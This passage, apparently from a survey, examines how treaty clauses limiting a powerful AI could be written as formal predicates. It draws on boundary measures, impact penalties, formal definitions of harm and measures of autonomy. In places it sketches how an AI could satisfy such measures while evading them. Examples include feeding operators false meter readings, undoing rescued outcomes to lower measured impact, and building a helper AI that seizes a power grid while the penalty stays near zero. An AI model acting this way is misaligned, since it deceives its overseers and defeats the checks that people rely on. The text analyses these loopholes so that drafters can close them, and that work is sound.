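- *A*, the active boundary, through which the inside affects the world: switches and outgoing orders
- *E*, the environment: everything else, including the AI

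The boundary is a Markov blanket if someone who knows its state gains nothing from the environment when predicting the inside, and the reverse. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leak. He calls the inward part infiltration:

infiltration = *I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

*V*′ and *A*′ are the states of the inside and the active boundary one moment later. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *E* improves a prediction of *V*′ and *A*′ for someone who already knows *V*, *A* and *P*. Critch then combines the values for all moments, for example by averaging them.

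If the AI uses a radio signal to alter the control room's software directly, infiltration is positive, because the meters and calls do not account for the change. But infiltration can be zero if the AI feeds the meters false readings, because they arrive through the passive boundary. A ban on infiltration alone would therefore permit the AI to deceive the operators in this way, and they might then shut down the grid themselves.

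The measure doesn't need a baseline, but somebody has to divide the world into the four parts and assign probabilities to its possible histories. If the AI jams the control room in every history with nonzero probability, knowing about the AI adds nothing to the prediction, so infiltration is zero. A constant load sends no bits for the same reason.

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that the first of these choices may be impossible in a purely physical model. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, such as the conditions at certain places and times. But people move in response to what they see, so no fixed set of places and times can contain a repair crew and nothing else if the crew's route depends on which line fails.

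John Wentworth replied that the variables can follow the person. For example, "the temperature at the surface of the skin" is well defined wherever the skin is. The post's author agreed that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption, but answered that such variables may no longer fit a causal model, and that the model is what distinguishes inputs from outputs. A treaty could avoid part of this dispute by listing the power stations and control rooms it protects, but it would still need a causal model of each.

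Markov blankets began as a tool for reasoning within a statistical model. In a related criticism, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that later writers in biology and philosophy confused them with physical boundaries. If so, finding a blanket in a model of a power station doesn't prove that the station has a corresponding boundary.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple wants to use boundaries to write formal rules against harming people or disrespecting their autonomy. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he gives a counterexample to the simplest rule, which would forbid crossing a person's boundary. A surgeon's knife crosses a patient's boundary, so a system that protected boundaries too strictly would stop an operation the patient had agreed to. He would like to add protocols for consent but does not yet know how to work out the mathematics.

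A rule against crossing the boundary would miss other things that people care about. Dalrymple agrees that clean air and water would need separate rules. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* reports his view that cancer would probably fall outside such a rule, because it develops inside the blanket. Substances that do cross the boundary raise the tolerance problem again. A commenter on Dalrymple's discussion asks how much of a toxin counts as a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide near other people.

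### Impact measures and their baselines

Impact measures quantify how much an AI has changed the world, without reference to boundaries. Researchers designed them as a training penalty to discourage side effects, but a treaty could instead set a maximum impact.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state, and counts the states that have become harder to reach:

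penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*))

*R*(*x*, *s*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the AI could get from state *x* to state *s*. Suppose a model has four states, all fully reachable from the baseline. If the AI melts a transformer that nobody can replace, making one state unreachable, the penalty is 1/4.

This improves on strict non-interference in the grid example. Raising the price to 11 carries almost no penalty, because the AI can stop buying and the price will return to 10. But a one-hour blackout also carries almost no penalty, because the grid can return to its earlier state. And a simple average gives every lost state the same weight, whether the AI has scratched a pylon or destroyed a city's water supply.

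The result also depends on the baseline. Researchers have tried three main ones, and each can reward behaviour that nobody wants:

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Stopping people from changing things |
| The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | Undoing good work after finishing it |
| The world as it would be if the AI did nothing at the present step | Leaving a hazard that an earlier step created |

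Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the starting-state baseline with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, on its way to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so an AI penalized against that baseline has a reason to take the sushi away. On a power grid, a non-interference rule that used this baseline would give the AI a reason to interfere by stopping engineers from dismantling an old power station.

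The never-acted baseline is the closest to Goguen and Meseguer's definition, but it has a counterexample in which a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off and break. The AI earns a reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt to reduce its measured impact, because the vase would have broken if the AI had never acted. An AI that had prevented a blackout could likewise reduce its measured impact by causing one.

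Comparing with inaction at the present step removes that incentive, because the rescued vase is already part of the baseline. But the baseline also includes any hazard the AI has created. If the AI opens a circuit breaker to do some work, then at the next step "doing nothing" means leaving it open, so the AI is not penalized for failing to close it.

Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, uses this last baseline but measures what the AI itself is able to achieve:

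penalty = average over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the AI could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and pursued that goal from then on. The goals serve only as a test set, and the AI isn't supposed to pursue them. The penalty counts gains in *Q*ᵢ as well as losses, so an AI that seized control of a grid would receive a large penalty because it could then achieve many more goals. This makes the measure well suited to an agreement with a party that might seek power.

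Stuart Armstrong found a way around the penalty. The AI builds a second AI, which is free to do anything. The second AI then restricts the first, so that the first can achieve exactly as much as it could have if it had done nothing. The penalty stays close to zero while the second AI takes over the grid. Drafters could count both machines as one party, but they would then need a definition of "built by the system" that covers every kind of helper, including people the first AI has persuaded.

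### Choosing the model

Article 4 can be stated exactly where it concerns computers. The parties would list the machines that run the infrastructure and the channels through which the AI may reach them. The AI would then prove that, in the model of the hardware, it does not affect those machines through any other channel. Limits on each channel, such as 10 megawatts of load, can be stated as conditions on a log.

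Any rule about effects beyond the listed machines depends on a model of the world, even when the effect is only on the price of electricity. The log shows that the town used 80 megawatts at a price of 11. If the town would have used the same amount without the AI, the price would have been 10, and the AI raised it by 1. But people use more electricity when it is cheaper. If they use 5 megawatts more for every unit the price falls, then without the AI the town would have used about 83.3 megawatts at a price of about 10.33, so the AI raised the price by only 0.67.

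With a tolerance of 0.75, the AI has broken the agreement under the first model and kept it under the second. Once the parties have chosen a model, they can prove the corresponding result. They can't use the log to choose between the models, because it doesn't record what people would have done at a lower price.

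## The promise to do no harm

Article 5 of the sample agreement forbids the system from harming people. Researchers have written exact definitions of harm that a computer can apply, so the article can be written as a predicate. But each definition needs a model of cause and effect, a scale of well-being and a baseline. Two parties who agree on everything in the record can choose these differently and reach opposite verdicts.

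### Rules against disturbing things

The First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction of the 1940s, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of this law into instructions for a software agent. In one of their examples, an agent told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

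The main instruction, "dont-disturb", protects a condition such as "this file is on the disk or has a copy on tape." If the condition is true of a file at the start, it must stay true after every step of the agent's plan. An agent that wants to delete a file with no copy on tape must copy it first or find another way to free space. A weaker instruction, "restore", requires only that the condition be true again when the plan ends, and a direct order overrides it. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail to search it must compress it again afterwards.

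"Dont-disturb" works very well as a predicate. It is a safety property, the agent can check each new step quickly, and no two such instructions can conflict, because each forbids only new violations. But it doesn't define harm, so people have to list the conditions that matter, and the agent protects only those.

The method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Under these assumptions, the state before the agent acted is the same as the state that would have existed if it had not acted, so either can serve as the baseline. In the real world the two differ. A patient who is slowly recovering, for instance, will be healthier next month than today if everyone leaves her alone.

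Weld and Etzioni leave open how to relax these assumptions. They also expect problems with Asimov's rule against allowing harm through inaction, because an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

### Comparing with what would have happened

Many philosophers define harm by a comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states formally, an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They replaced "without it" with a default action, which whoever uses the formula must choose. Leaving out background facts such as the person's medical history, the formula is:

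harm = sum over *z* of *P*(*z* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*d*, *z*) − *U*(*a*, *y*))

- *a* is what the system did, and *y* is the outcome.
- *d* is the default action, and *z* is an outcome it might have had.
- *P*(*z* | *a*, *y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to *z*, given what actually happened.
- *U* is how good an action and its outcome are for the person.

The maximum ensures that a case in which the default would have been worse counts as zero harm, not as negative harm.

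Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors prefer Treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

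The 10% figure depends on the assumption that fatal reactions to Treatment 2 are equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. Treatment 2 harms nobody if the only patients who react fatally are those who would have died anyway, and it harms 20% if they are all patients who would have recovered. The survival rates are the same in all three cases, so even a complete register of treatments and deaths could not show which case is true.

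The measure can be useful with a good model of cause and effect. Richens and colleagues used one fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that lowering the dose from the most effective level could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

They also proved a limit on simpler rules that score a system only by what it did, in what circumstances, and how things turned out. Under mild assumptions about what people want, for any such rule, the world could change so that the rule favours a needlessly harmful action, even though another available action would do less harm and be at least as good for people on average. A treaty that only listed bad outcomes would be a rule of this kind.

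### When something else would have done the damage

In one hypothetical case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that the drone did them no harm. Philosophers call this problem preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses the case to argue that a definition of harm needs a better account of causation.

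Their definition starts from a causal model, a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. For the drone, the variables might be "the drone bombs", "the rebels kill the refugees" and "the refugees die". The rebels kill the refugees only if the drone doesn't bomb, and the refugees die if the drone bombs or the rebels kill them.

An event *x*, rather than an alternative *x*′, caused an outcome *o*, rather than *o*′, if three conditions hold:

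- **AC1.** Both *x* and *o* happened.
- **AC2.** If *x*′ had happened instead, with some set of other variables (possibly none) kept at their actual values, the outcome would have been *o*′.
- **AC3.** The event *x* contains no superfluous part.

In fact the rebels killed nobody, because the drone bombed first. If we remove the bombing but still assume that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

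The definition of harm adds a utility for each outcome and a default utility, which is the level of well-being that the parties treat as normal. The event *x* harmed a person if:

- **H1.** The outcome *o* is worse for the person than the default.
- **H2.** For some alternative *x*′, the event *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than an outcome that is better for the person.

For what they call strict harm, Beckers and colleagues add a third condition:

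- **H3.** If *x*′ had happened, with nothing else kept fixed, the person would have been at least as well off as in *o*.

If the default is being alive, the drone strictly harmed the refugees. H3 matters in another example, in which a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model includes only two options, hitting the fence or carrying straight on, and carrying straight on would have hurt Bob much more. In that model the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about what the car could have done, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

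Applying the definition can take a very long time if the model has many variables. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, shows that the problem is in the complexity class DP, which lies within PSPACE. Shamir's theorem therefore implies that a weak verifier could check a superintelligence's claim that, in a given model, an action harmed nobody.

*Quantifying Harm* also recalculates the treatment example, comparing each treatment with every available alternative and taking a cured patient as the default. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% it kills. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients instead of none. Beckers and colleagues accept the same facts about the patients as Richens and colleagues, but they object to "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would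 then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that researchers normally compare a medicine with a placebo.

### One village and four verdicts

Suppose the system builds an irrigation canal past a village. Income per head was 50 before the project and is 60 after it. If the canal had taken another route, income would have been 80. The system has harmed the village if the baseline is 80, but not if it is 50.

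*Quantifying Harm* gives a formula for the amount of harm. For each alternative that meets the conditions on causation, the formula subtracts the utility of the actual outcome from the lower of the default and the utility of the alternative outcome. The harm is the largest of these differences, or zero if none is positive. The table assumes that income would have stayed at 50 without a canal.

| Options in the causal model | Measure of well-being | Baseline | Harm |
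|---|---|---|---|
| No canal, actual route, other route | Income | 50 | 0 |
| No canal, actual route, other route | Income | 80 | 20 |
| No canal, actual route | Income | 80 | 0 |
| No canal, actual route, other route | Income, minus 15 if the village loses its clean well | 50 | 5 |

In the third row, the engineers consider the other route impossible and leave it out of the model. The only alternative is then an income of 50, and the outcome with the canal is no worse than that. In the last row, the canal has polluted the well, which lowers the village's well-being to 45. Each of the three inputs can therefore change the verdict, so the parties have to agree on all of them before anyone can start a proof.

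The baseline of 50 has the advantage of coming straight from the record, but it misses harm to someone whose life was improving. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a mother who drugs her recovering child so that he stays exactly as ill as he was. He is no worse off than before, but she has plainly harmed him. The same would be true of a village that was on its way to 80 until a canal held it at 60.

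Using what would otherwise have happened as the baseline covers that case but creates a different problem. In another of their examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, so by this comparison he has done Batman no harm. A treaty partner could exploit this. If it had arranged to flood the village unless it took half the harvest, taking half the harvest would count as a benefit. The drafters can prevent this by naming a fixed default, such as the system taking no action, though this kind of baseline has its own faults, as it does in measures of side effects.

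Philosophers also disagree about whether a single correct baseline exists. Alastair Norcross argues that the context of a conversation determines which comparison a speaker has in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that some acts are harmful without qualification. The parties to a treaty can write a baseline into the text without resolving this dispute.

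### Omissions and unborn people

If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. The counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that he only failed to do Robin a favour. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by making life without the clubs the default utility. Both agree that the default can change, for example if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season for years, because he could then reasonably expect them.

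If a superintelligence could cure cancer, its obligations would depend on the choice of default. If the default is people's present state of health, the system may withhold the cure forever without harming anyone. If the default is good health, every death from cancer counts as a harm, and Article 5 obliges the system to work for people without limit.

Causation also raises difficulties that a default doesn't remove. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we keep fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer harmed him under conditions AC2 and H2. That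 conclusion is doubtful, even though keeping a fact fixed gave the right answer for the drone.

They also compare two stories. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which stops a rival from taking two. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter did not harm the captive. Yet the two stories have the same causal model and utilities, so any test that uses only these must give the same result for both. Richens and colleagues distinguish the stories by choosing which causal paths to count. They ignore the thief's effect on his rival but include the shooter's effect on the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets people adjust the model until it gives the answer they want. Their own definition could distinguish the stories only by giving them different defaults, which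 is also a free choice. The parties to a treaty should make such choices before any dispute arises.

An action can also affect which people come to exist. Suppose the system plans a city's growth for a century. Its plan influences who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually none of the residents would have existed under a different plan. If the plan leaves the city polluted, none of them would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One response is that harming someone requires only causing them to be in a bad state, such as pain, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. Gardner (2014) rejects that account of harming but argues that other solutions based on harm may still work.

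The definition by Beckers and colleagues suggests comparing the plans while holding fixed the fact that a resident was born. Under a different plan, the same resident would breathe clean air. The polluting plan therefore harmed her, provided that the default is a life with clean air. But to decide whether it strictly harmed her, the parties would have to say how good her life is compared with never having existed, which they could not determine from any record.

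### Whether to abandon the concept

The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks that such difficulties show a fault in the concept itself. According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2018), he considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but thinks omissions and preemption are fatal to it. No rival has won much support either. In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" of different ideas and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. He thinks it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that early chemists invoked to explain fire.

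Johansson and Risberg reply that a simple analysis is correct: to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. They think the usual accounts fail by replacing this idea with something that only resembles it. For example, an expert may believe that the economy is in trouble, which she would not believe if it were healthy. Comparing the two situations makes her belief look harmful, although it affects nothing.

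This is a reasonable defence of the concept, since many useful ideas have no definition in simpler terms, but it doesn't help with Article 5. Johansson and Risberg don't analyse "adversely affect", and they count it as an advantage that their account leaves unclear cases unclear, whereas a predicate has to be true or false in each case. Drafters can follow Bradley's advice without accepting his argument, because a treaty needs only a condition that both sides accept, whether or not it matches the ordinary meaning of "harm".

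### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether a given case is harmful, and let *S* be the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) is a person's average uncertainty about *O*, in bits, before consulting the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) is the amount by which the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is:

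*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*)

Some uncertainty about harm always remains. The proof is by contradiction. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks, but a complete specification would determine harm fully.

Young's first step assumes what the theorem was supposed to establish, that harm always includes something the specification leaves out. Being external to a description is not enough to make the description incomplete. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note and has one bit of entropy, but the note contains that whole bit.

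The theorem also fails when there is no initial uncertainty, since it would then require zero to be less than zero. A later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), corrects this by requiring *H*(*O*) to be greater than zero. It derives the theorem partly from the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about its source. But that inequality allows the two sides to be equal, as they are for the coin and the note, so the result still depends on the same premise.

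Young suggests measuring *H*(*O*) by asking people to classify cases and seeing how much they disagree, which gives the claim more substance. If three quarters of them call a case harmful and a quarter don't, the entropy is about 0.8 bits, and no single verdict can match everyone's opinion. But a treaty doesn't have to match everyone's opinion, so the parties could agree to follow the majority of a human panel, which would give the case a definite answer.

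The later abstract also reports a proof that even a simplified version of checking a statement's own meaning is NP-complete. Such problems can take extremely long to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check, so the difficulty is a much smaller obstacle when the stronger party does the solving.

Young presents the broader claims about ambiguous concepts as conjectures and accepts that others could challenge the theorem's assumptions. The practical conclusion, that any definition of harm will probably miss something, may well be right. But Waismann's argument about open texture supports it better, because it explains that the gaps come from cases nobody foresaw.

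### Narrower promises

The parties could replace "harm" with something they can count, such as deaths. A limit of zero would rule out many ordinary activities. *Quantifying Harm* uses an illustrative figure of one fatal accident per million car journeys. At that rate, a system that drove people on 100 million journeys a year would be involved in about 100 fatal accidents. The parties would therefore have to set the limit above zero, and they would still need a causal model to define "deaths caused by the system".

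A limit on all deaths, whatever their cause, can be checked using only a register of deaths. Suppose a country has 600,000 deaths a year and sets that as the limit. If the system's medicines prevent 100,000 of those deaths, it could kill 100,000 other people and still comply. It would also be in breach if an epidemic it had nothing to do with pushed deaths above the limit. Also, no limit on deaths covers other kinds of harm.

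Total harm also doesn't show who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One affects people at random, and the other affects only members of a poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. They suggest adding a penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. This works only for groups that the drafters list.

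A list of injuries covers more than deaths. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's account of harming, as quoted by Richens and colleagues, mentions pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. With such a list, the parties don't need a general scale of well-being, but they still need a test for causation and, as with a rule about boundaries, an exception for surgery. The list also omits losses that leave someone well off. Richens and colleagues point out that stealing half of a lottery prize harms the winner, who is still rich and has none of the listed injuries. Because pain isn't recorded directly, the parties would have to use medical reports as a proxy or train a model to imitate human judgements of harm.

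The easiest promises to verify are about the machine itself rather than the people it might harm. Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. These limits are safety properties, and a log of motor readings would be enough to check them. But a robot arm that never pushes with more than 20 newtons can still press the button that opens a dam. A system without a body would satisfy all such limits even if it persuaded a person to press the button.

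## Respect for human autonomy

Article 6 of the sample agreement requires the system to respect human autonomy. A system could violate this article without injuring anyone, for example by arranging people's lives so thoroughly that they had nothing left to decide. Economists and computer scientists have exactly defined several things "autonomy" could mean: having options, having the last word on one's own affairs, and being able to reach one's goals. Drafters could turn any of these definitions into a predicate, but each would permit conduct the article ought to forbid.

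### Counting options

The simplest version of this term is "The system leaves everyone with at least as much freedom of choice as before." Suppose a woman could previously travel to work by train or car, and can now travel only by bus or bicycle. To decide whether she has lost freedom, the parties need a way to rank sets of options.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field, gives them in symbols. In words, they are:

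- **No choice.** All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts the options. In the woman's case, the train alone and the bus alone offer the same freedom, so by independence {train, car} and {bus, car} do too. The car alone and the bicycle alone also offer the same freedom, so {bus, car} and {bus, bicycle} do too. By transitivity, {train, car} offers the same freedom as {bus, bicycle}, so under this ranking she has lost no freedom. Similar steps show that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

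Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a naive principle. Counting implies that a person who can choose between a red car and a blue car has as much freedom as one who can choose between a red car and a train. This follows from the independence axiom, which takes no account of how similar a new option is to the existing ones. A system that closed a town's hospital, library and railway station could restore the count by opening three identical ice-cream stalls. The count also depends on how the parties describe the options, since a train could count as one option or as 300, one for each seat.

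Economists have tried to repair the rule by measuring how diverse the options are. In a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, which Ryan describes, somebody first decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the options into the fewest possible groups of similar ones. The rule counts the groups, so the two cars count once. But a set of 100 options has 4,950 pairs to judge, and "similar" is open-textured, because the system may invent options that nobody has compared with the others. Another approach measures the range of the options. Under one of its axioms, a worker who can choose between 20 and 40 hours a week gains no freedom from the option of working 30.

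Another repair is to compare sets of options by people's preferences. If freedom matters only as a means of getting what one wants, a set of options is as good as its best option. A system that could predict everyone's favourite could then remove all the other options without reducing anyone's freedom. One way to prevent this is to count the options too, so that a set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. That rule would stop the system from replacing five poor jobs with one excellent job, even if the person wanted the exchange.

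All these rankings assume that people can simply choose an outcome. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that outcomes often depend on other people too. A badly paid worker is free to join a strike, for example, but whether she gets a raise or loses her job may depend on how many others join. One of their abstract examples fits a woman whose heating has three buttons, while an AI controls three settings:

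| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | Warm | Cool | Cold |
| Button B | Cool | Cold | Warm |
| Button C | Cold | Warm | Cool |

Each button can produce any of the three temperatures, depending on the AI's setting, and for any given setting, her choice of button determines the temperature. But if the AI chooses its setting after she presses a button, or can predict which one she will press, it can make the house cold every time, leaving her with no control over the temperature even though she still has all her buttons.

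### The liberal paradox

Autonomy can also mean that some matters are a person's own business. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the examples of the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or belly. He formalizes this by calling a person decisive over two outcomes if society must follow her preference between them, whatever everyone else wants.

Suppose an agreement promises that each person decides whether he or she reads a certain book, and that the system carries out any change that everybody prefers. The second promise seems the least controversial benefit a powerful AI could provide. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom Sen calls the prude and the lewd. Three outcomes are possible: the prude reads the book (*P*), the lewd reads it (*L*), or nobody reads it (*N*).

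The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd enjoy it. The prude's ranking is therefore *N*, *P*, *L*. The lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it, so the lewd's ranking is *P*, *L*, *N*. It follows that:

1. *N* ranks above *P*, because the prude prefers *N* and decides whether the prude reads.
2. *L* ranks above *N*, because the lewd prefers *L* and decides whether the lewd reads.
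3. *P* ranks above *L*, because both of them prefer *P*.

So *P* ranks above *L*, *L* above *N*, and *N* above *P*. The ranking is circular, so the system breaks a promise whatever happens to the book. Giving it to the prude overrides the prude's choice, giving it to nobody overrides the lewd's choice, and giving it to the lewd rejects a change that both of them want.

Sen proved more generally that no rule can handle every possible combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and make at least two people each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Conflicts can be rare. If there are no ties, two people can rank three outcomes in 36 combinations, and the two promises about the book conflict in only two of these. But if a treaty applied both promises to every household and village, such a conflict would probably arise eventually. The system would then have to break one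 of the promises through no fault of its own, and it could choose which one.

Drafters can avoid the conflict by stating which promise takes priority. They could also tell the system to ignore "nosy" preferences, those about other people's private affairs, since the paradox arises only when people have them. The treaty would then have to define private affairs. Or they could let people trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd agreed not to, and both would be happier without anyone overriding either of them.

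The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom has a similar problem. On this account, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. This describes life beside a benevolent superintelligence fairly well. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a formal version of Pettit's idea closely resembles Sen's condition and leads to a version of Sen's paradox. It adds that republicans cannot easily avoid the paradox by ruling out certain preferences.

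### Rights as rules of a game

A common reply to Sen is that he formalized the wrong thing. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue in *Individual Rights Revisited* that his definition often conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right, and they give a counterexample with only two people, who have two shirts each.

Each person can wear white or blue. Ann likes to match Ben, and Ben likes to differ from Ann. In full, with Ann's shirt first, their rankings are:

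- **Ann:** white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white
- **Ben:** white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue

Ann and Ben dress at the same time without knowing each other's preferences, and each picks the shirt whose worst result is least bad. For Ann, the worst result of wearing white is her third choice and the worst result of wearing blue is her last choice, so she wears white. The same is true of Ben, so both wear white. Yet Ben prefers white–blue to white–white, and these outcomes differ only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive over that pair, as Sen's definition allows, the definition implies that somebody violated his right, but nobody did, because he chose his shirt freely.

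Gaertner and his co-authors therefore define rights by the actions that people may take rather than by rankings of outcomes. They use a game form, which lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. Ben's right means that he may wear either shirt and nobody may stop him. This definition suits a treaty better than Sen's because a log can record that the system locked a wardrobe, but not what Ben would have preferred to wear.

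It doesn't remove the conflict with unanimous preferences. If the prude and the lewd each have a copy of the book and choose freely, the lewd will presumably read it and the prude won't, although both would prefer the reverse.

Some rights also depend on motives, which a list of actions leaves out. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker, but not because of her religion. The dismissal looks the same either way, so they consider the employer's whole plan. "Dismiss her whatever her religion" and "keep her whatever her religion" are permissible plans, but "dismiss her if she is a Hindu and keep her if she is a Muslim" is not.

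A rule against religious discrimination would be easier to apply to a computer program than to a human employer. The rule compares two runs that differ only in the worker's religion, so it is a hyperproperty, and two runs are enough to refute it. A system could also prove that its program satisfies the rule. The proof would not rule out discrimination by surname or place of birth unless the drafters varied those as well.

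Threats also make it hard to determine from a record of actions whether someone's rights were violated. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A husband intends to punish his wife if she does, and she stays at home. If she would have gone out without the threat, he has violated her right. If she would have stayed at home anyway, they think he has not, although his plan is still troubling. The record is the same in both cases, because she stayed at home and he did nothing. A treaty could forbid the plan itself, so that nobody would have to find out what she wanted, and a system with a known program could prove that it had no such plan.

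### Power to reach one's goals

*Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, takes a more physical view of freedom. It is the amount of information that a person's actions can transmit to the future state of the world:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the person's action, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *I* is mutual information, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Someone with four buttons that reliably open four different doors has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all the buttons open the same door, her empowerment is zero. Unlike a count of options, empowerment doesn't increase when a button that does nothing new is added. But someone with 1,024 unlabelled buttons that each do something different has an empowerment of 10 bits, even if she doesn't know which one she needs.

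Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced this with a measure of how many goals a person can actually reach:

power = log₂ (sum over goals *g* of *V*(*g*)²)

*V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, taking into account her mistakes, her habits and what other people do. The exponent can be any number above 1, and it makes reliable options count for more. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of two goals she pursues has 1 bit of power. Someone who has a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

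Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into one total by adding up 2^(−ξ × power) for everyone. The AI tries to keep this total low, now and in the future. The number ξ determines how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. They chose ξ = 1 so that giving one person more power could never make up for taking away another's last choice between two things. If two people have 1 bit of power each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses that bit, the total exceeds 1 however much power the other gains.

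This protection fails with three or more people. Three people with 1 bit each give a total of 1.5. If the robot takes one person's last choice and gives the other two 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement under the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a newer version of the theory, proves that protection against gains by *k* others with 1 bit each requires 2^ξ − 1 to be at least *k*. For the world's population, ξ would have to be about 33.

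The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small simulated grid. A simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot did not know which square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to help without guessing what someone wants, but a test with one simulated person in a small grid provides little evidence about how the approach would work with billions of real people.

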